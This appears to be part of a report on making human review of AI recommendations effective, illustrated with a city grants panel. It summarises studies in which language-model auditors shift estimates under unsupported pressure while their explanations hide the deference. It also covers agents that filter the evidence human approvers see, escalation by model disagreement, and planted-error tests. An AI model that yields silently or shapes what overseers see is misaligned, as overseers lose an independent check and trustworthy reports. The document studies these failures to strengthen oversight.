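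The warning is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. Some of it comes from programmers describing how hard it is to stay engaged while supervising coding agents all day. A panel that meets a few times a year is less likely to develop approval fatigue over the year, but could easily develop it within one long session. The paper collects remedies from other research and doesn't test them together. It also acknowledges that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that timing people's reviews is a form of workplace surveillance.

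### When the model gives way to the reviewer

Human review provides a second, independent judgement only if the model doesn't simply adopt the reviewer's opinion. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) tested this by having models play the auditor of a fictional company's accounts. Each model estimated, for example, how much the company should set aside for debts that customers might not pay. The model then received a message saying that somebody considered the estimate too high or too low and asking it to reconsider, with no new information.

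The experiment covered 9,050 such follow-ups across twelve settings, each pairing one model with a particular amount of reasoning. Messages from the partner in charge of the audit significantly shifted the average estimate in nine settings. Messages from a colleague of equal rank and from a reviewer at another firm each did so in seven. The client's finance chief had much less influence. When the finance chief called an estimate too high, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered it. Hints of a promotion or a job made the models less likely to give way.

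GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 moved almost only towards the more cautious figure. Most of the other settings moved in whichever direction the partner pushed. Sonnet 5.5's answers after "too low" and "too high" differed by about half the gap between the company's figure and the audit team's. In one case, the company had recorded $850,000 and the audit team expected about $1.95 million, so roughly $550,000 would depend on one unsupported opinion.

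The models that changed their estimates usually recalculated them from the case file, and only a minority of their explanations mentioned the challenger. Someone who read only the final explanation could think the reviewer and the model had reached the same figure independently, when the model had deferred. Wang expects the same when two models review each other. Reid and colleagues call the result "false consensus". A second model can help pick out suspicious files, but it can't replace a person who examines them.

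The models weren't necessarily wrong to give way, because the cases had no correct answer and a human auditor might reasonably recalculate when a partner objects. The study included no people for comparison and tried only one challenge at a time. The models did respond to evidence, as supporting documents significantly changed their first estimates in eleven of the twelve settings. Wang suggests instructing a model to treat an unsupported challenge as a request for evidence, but hasn't tested this.

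If the chair of the city panel tells the model that its score for the orchestra is too low, the minutes shouldn't list the model as a second supporter. The city should save the score the model gave before anyone commented, log the exact wording of each challenge, and accept a revised score only if the challenger pointed to a fact in the application.

### When the important choices come before the review

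Even a reviewer whom the model never flatters can judge only what they are shown. Davidovic (2026) develops this point for military targeting in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. One step combines drone video, intercepted messages, patrol reports and other data into a single picture. A language-model agent could do this by deciding which sensor to consult next, which report to discount and when to ask a person.

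Davidovic argues that human judgement has to be at least part of the explanation for why a strike hit one target and not another. If an agent selected and interpreted the evidence, the officer who approves the strike contributes too little to meet this standard. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police left out a solid alibi. The police's omission explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the charge.

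Davidovic argues that the judgement people exercise when they design and test the agent is not enough, because the agent later breaks orders into its own sub-goals and revises them, so the designers' intentions no longer explain the result. People also can't supervise the agent as it works, because there is too much data moving too fast, and they would need another AI to do it for them. Davidovic concludes that a human sign-off in such cases is "little more than window-dressing", and that it distracts from safeguards that could work, such as tougher testing and fixed limits that no language model interprets.

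This is a philosophical argument about systems whose workings are mostly secret, and Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have adopted them. Commanders have always relied on staff to filter information, but they can ask an analyst what was left out and why, and hold the analyst responsible for the answer. Nobody can do this with an agent that makes thousands of choices in a few minutes.

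The city panel has weeks rather than minutes, and any member can open any of the 200 applications. But if members read only the model's summaries, they are in the same position as the prosecutor. They can avoid this by working from the applications when they check a recommendation.

### Two checks on the grants panel

The city can check whether its review is realistic by comparing the time members have with the time the applications need. Suppose its models recommend which of the 200 applications are eligible, and a member has three hours to review the recommendations. That leaves 54 seconds for each application. If all five members split the applications, each one gets four and a half minutes from one person. Reading an application properly takes perhaps ten minutes, so one member could read 18 in three hours and would need about 33 hours to read all 200.

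The second check measures how many errors reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, in a model's output. The city could take past applications with known answers, add 20 wrong recommendations and give members the usual time to review them. If members catch 8 of the 20, or 40 percent, about 6 of 10 real errors in the next round would get through.

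With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 19 to 64 percent, so between 4 and 8 of the 10 might get through. The test will also overstate the catch rate if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or if members look harder because they know about the test. The city should use past applications for this, because an error planted in a live round could affect a real decision if somebody forgets to remove it.

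The test should also count the correct recommendations that members reverse. Suppose a round has 10 wrong recommendations and 190 correct ones. If members catch 4 of the wrong ones but reverse 5 percent of the correct ones, they fix 4 mistakes and make 9 or 10 new ones. The review would then do more harm than good, even though each correction would look like proof that it works.

### What each arrangement catches and costs

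Having people read every file before the decision takes effect is the most thorough arrangement and the slowest. Escalation takes less work because people read only the cases that some signal marks as doubtful. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, measured how well disagreement between models works as that signal. People bet on real events in prediction markets, so somebody has to establish what happened. In the study, three models separately answered 1,189 yes-or-no questions about such events, using the same search results.

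When all three models agreed, they were right 88.3 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for the majority answer when they split two to one. But agreement was so common that 114 of the 203 errors were unanimous. People reviewing only the split questions would have seen only the other 89. Kota therefore also used the models' stated confidence. Answers that were both unanimous and highly confident were right 97.9 percent of the time. They covered 47 percent of the questions and included only about 12 errors. People would have had to review the other 53 percent.

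The table applies these proportions to the city's 200 applications, assuming 10 errors and ten minutes to read each file. For appeals, the assumptions are that the models reject 40 applicants, 6 of them wrongly, and that a third of the 40 appeal.

| Arrangement | Errors that reach a careful reader, out of 10 | Reading time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members approve every recommendation before it takes effect | 10 | 33 hours | Errors in files they skim to save time |
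| Members read the files on which the models split | About 4 | 6 hours | Errors that the models share |
| Members read every file unless the models are unanimous and confident | About 9 | 18 hours | Shared errors made with confidence |
| Members read 18 files chosen at random | About 1 | 3 hours | Most individual errors |
| An outside auditor examines the round | Depends on the sample | The auditor's fee | Errors the city can no longer reverse |
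| Rejected applicants appeal | About 2 | 2 hours | Wrong approvals, and applicants who don't appeal |

Judging eligibility is a different task from checking news events, and Kota set the confidence cutoff using the same questions that supplied the results. The city therefore has to use past applications to check whether its own models are right more often when they are more confident.

A random sample finds few errors, but it is the only one of the cheaper arrangements that gives a fair estimate of how many there are. It also includes unanimous cases, where agreement is weak evidence of correctness if the models share their mistakes. Finding no errors in a sample of 18 is only limited reassurance, because the city would get that result about 5 percent of the time even if 29 of the 200 recommendations were wrong.

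An outside auditor can, for example, compare the supplier's summaries with the raw logs or test for steering across many groups, which members can't do. Audits usually come too late to help a particular applicant. Mitchell and colleagues recommend audits but don't measure what problems they find. The auditor shouldn't report to whoever bought the system.

Appeals have the opposite strength, because applicants know facts about their own case that nobody else would think to check, as the kitchen knew that it had sent a budget. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the time or knowledge to appeal. Appeals can therefore supplement other checks but not replace them. When an appeal succeeds, the city should also search other files for the same fault.

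The city would probably get the best value by having its five members read every file except those on which the models were unanimous and confident, plus a random 18 of that group. This would take about 21 hours in total, or a little over four hours each. Without the models, dividing all 200 files between them would take each member less than seven hours. The models therefore save each member about two and a half hours and give most files a second assessment. The council should use this figure to decide whether the models are worth the price, rather than the supplier's estimate, which may leave out the time spent checking.

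### A protocol for the panel

The table sets out a protocol for the city. The overseer is the official from another department, who is not on the panel or involved in buying the system.

| Stage | What happens | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | The city publishes its reasons for using the models, their results on past applications and the results of the planted-error test. The council votes. | The council can refuse to allow the models. |
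| Before the round | The overseer checks that members have enough time and rehearses switching the models off. | The overseer can postpone the start. |
| During the review | Members record their own judgements, see the recommendations and read the files that the rule assigns to them. The system logs every challenge to a model. | Any member can hold an application until a second member has read it. The overseer can withdraw the models from the round. |
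| Before the letters go out | A member checks the reason for each refusal against the application. | The chair can hold the letters. |
| After the decision | Somebody who took no part in the round hears appeals. An outside auditor examines the round once a year. | The person hearing appeals can reverse a refusal. The council can end the contract. |

The overseer should be able to withdraw the models without the panel's permission, but should have to publish the reason. Grants can still go ahead, because members then finish the round themselves.

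The city should agree in advance which events oblige the overseer to act, because by the middle of a round everybody has reasons to carry on. One such event is the supplier changing the model. Another is members catching fewer than half of the errors in a planted-error test, as in the example above. A third is finding two or more errors in the random sample of 18. The sample would contain that many about 3 percent of the time if only 2 of the roughly 95 unanimous and confident recommendations were wrong, and more than 90 percent of the time if 19 were wrong.

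Reversing a refusal is useful only if there is money left to award. The city can delay all payments until the deadline for appeals has passed, or keep part of the fund in reserve.

The panel also needs enough time to finish the work if the overseer switches off the models. If members have set aside only four hours each and the fund must award its grants by Friday, the overseer has no real option to switch them off. Each member would have to read 40 files without the models, so the city should book seven hours of everyone's time before the round begins and release any unused hours only when the last check is complete.
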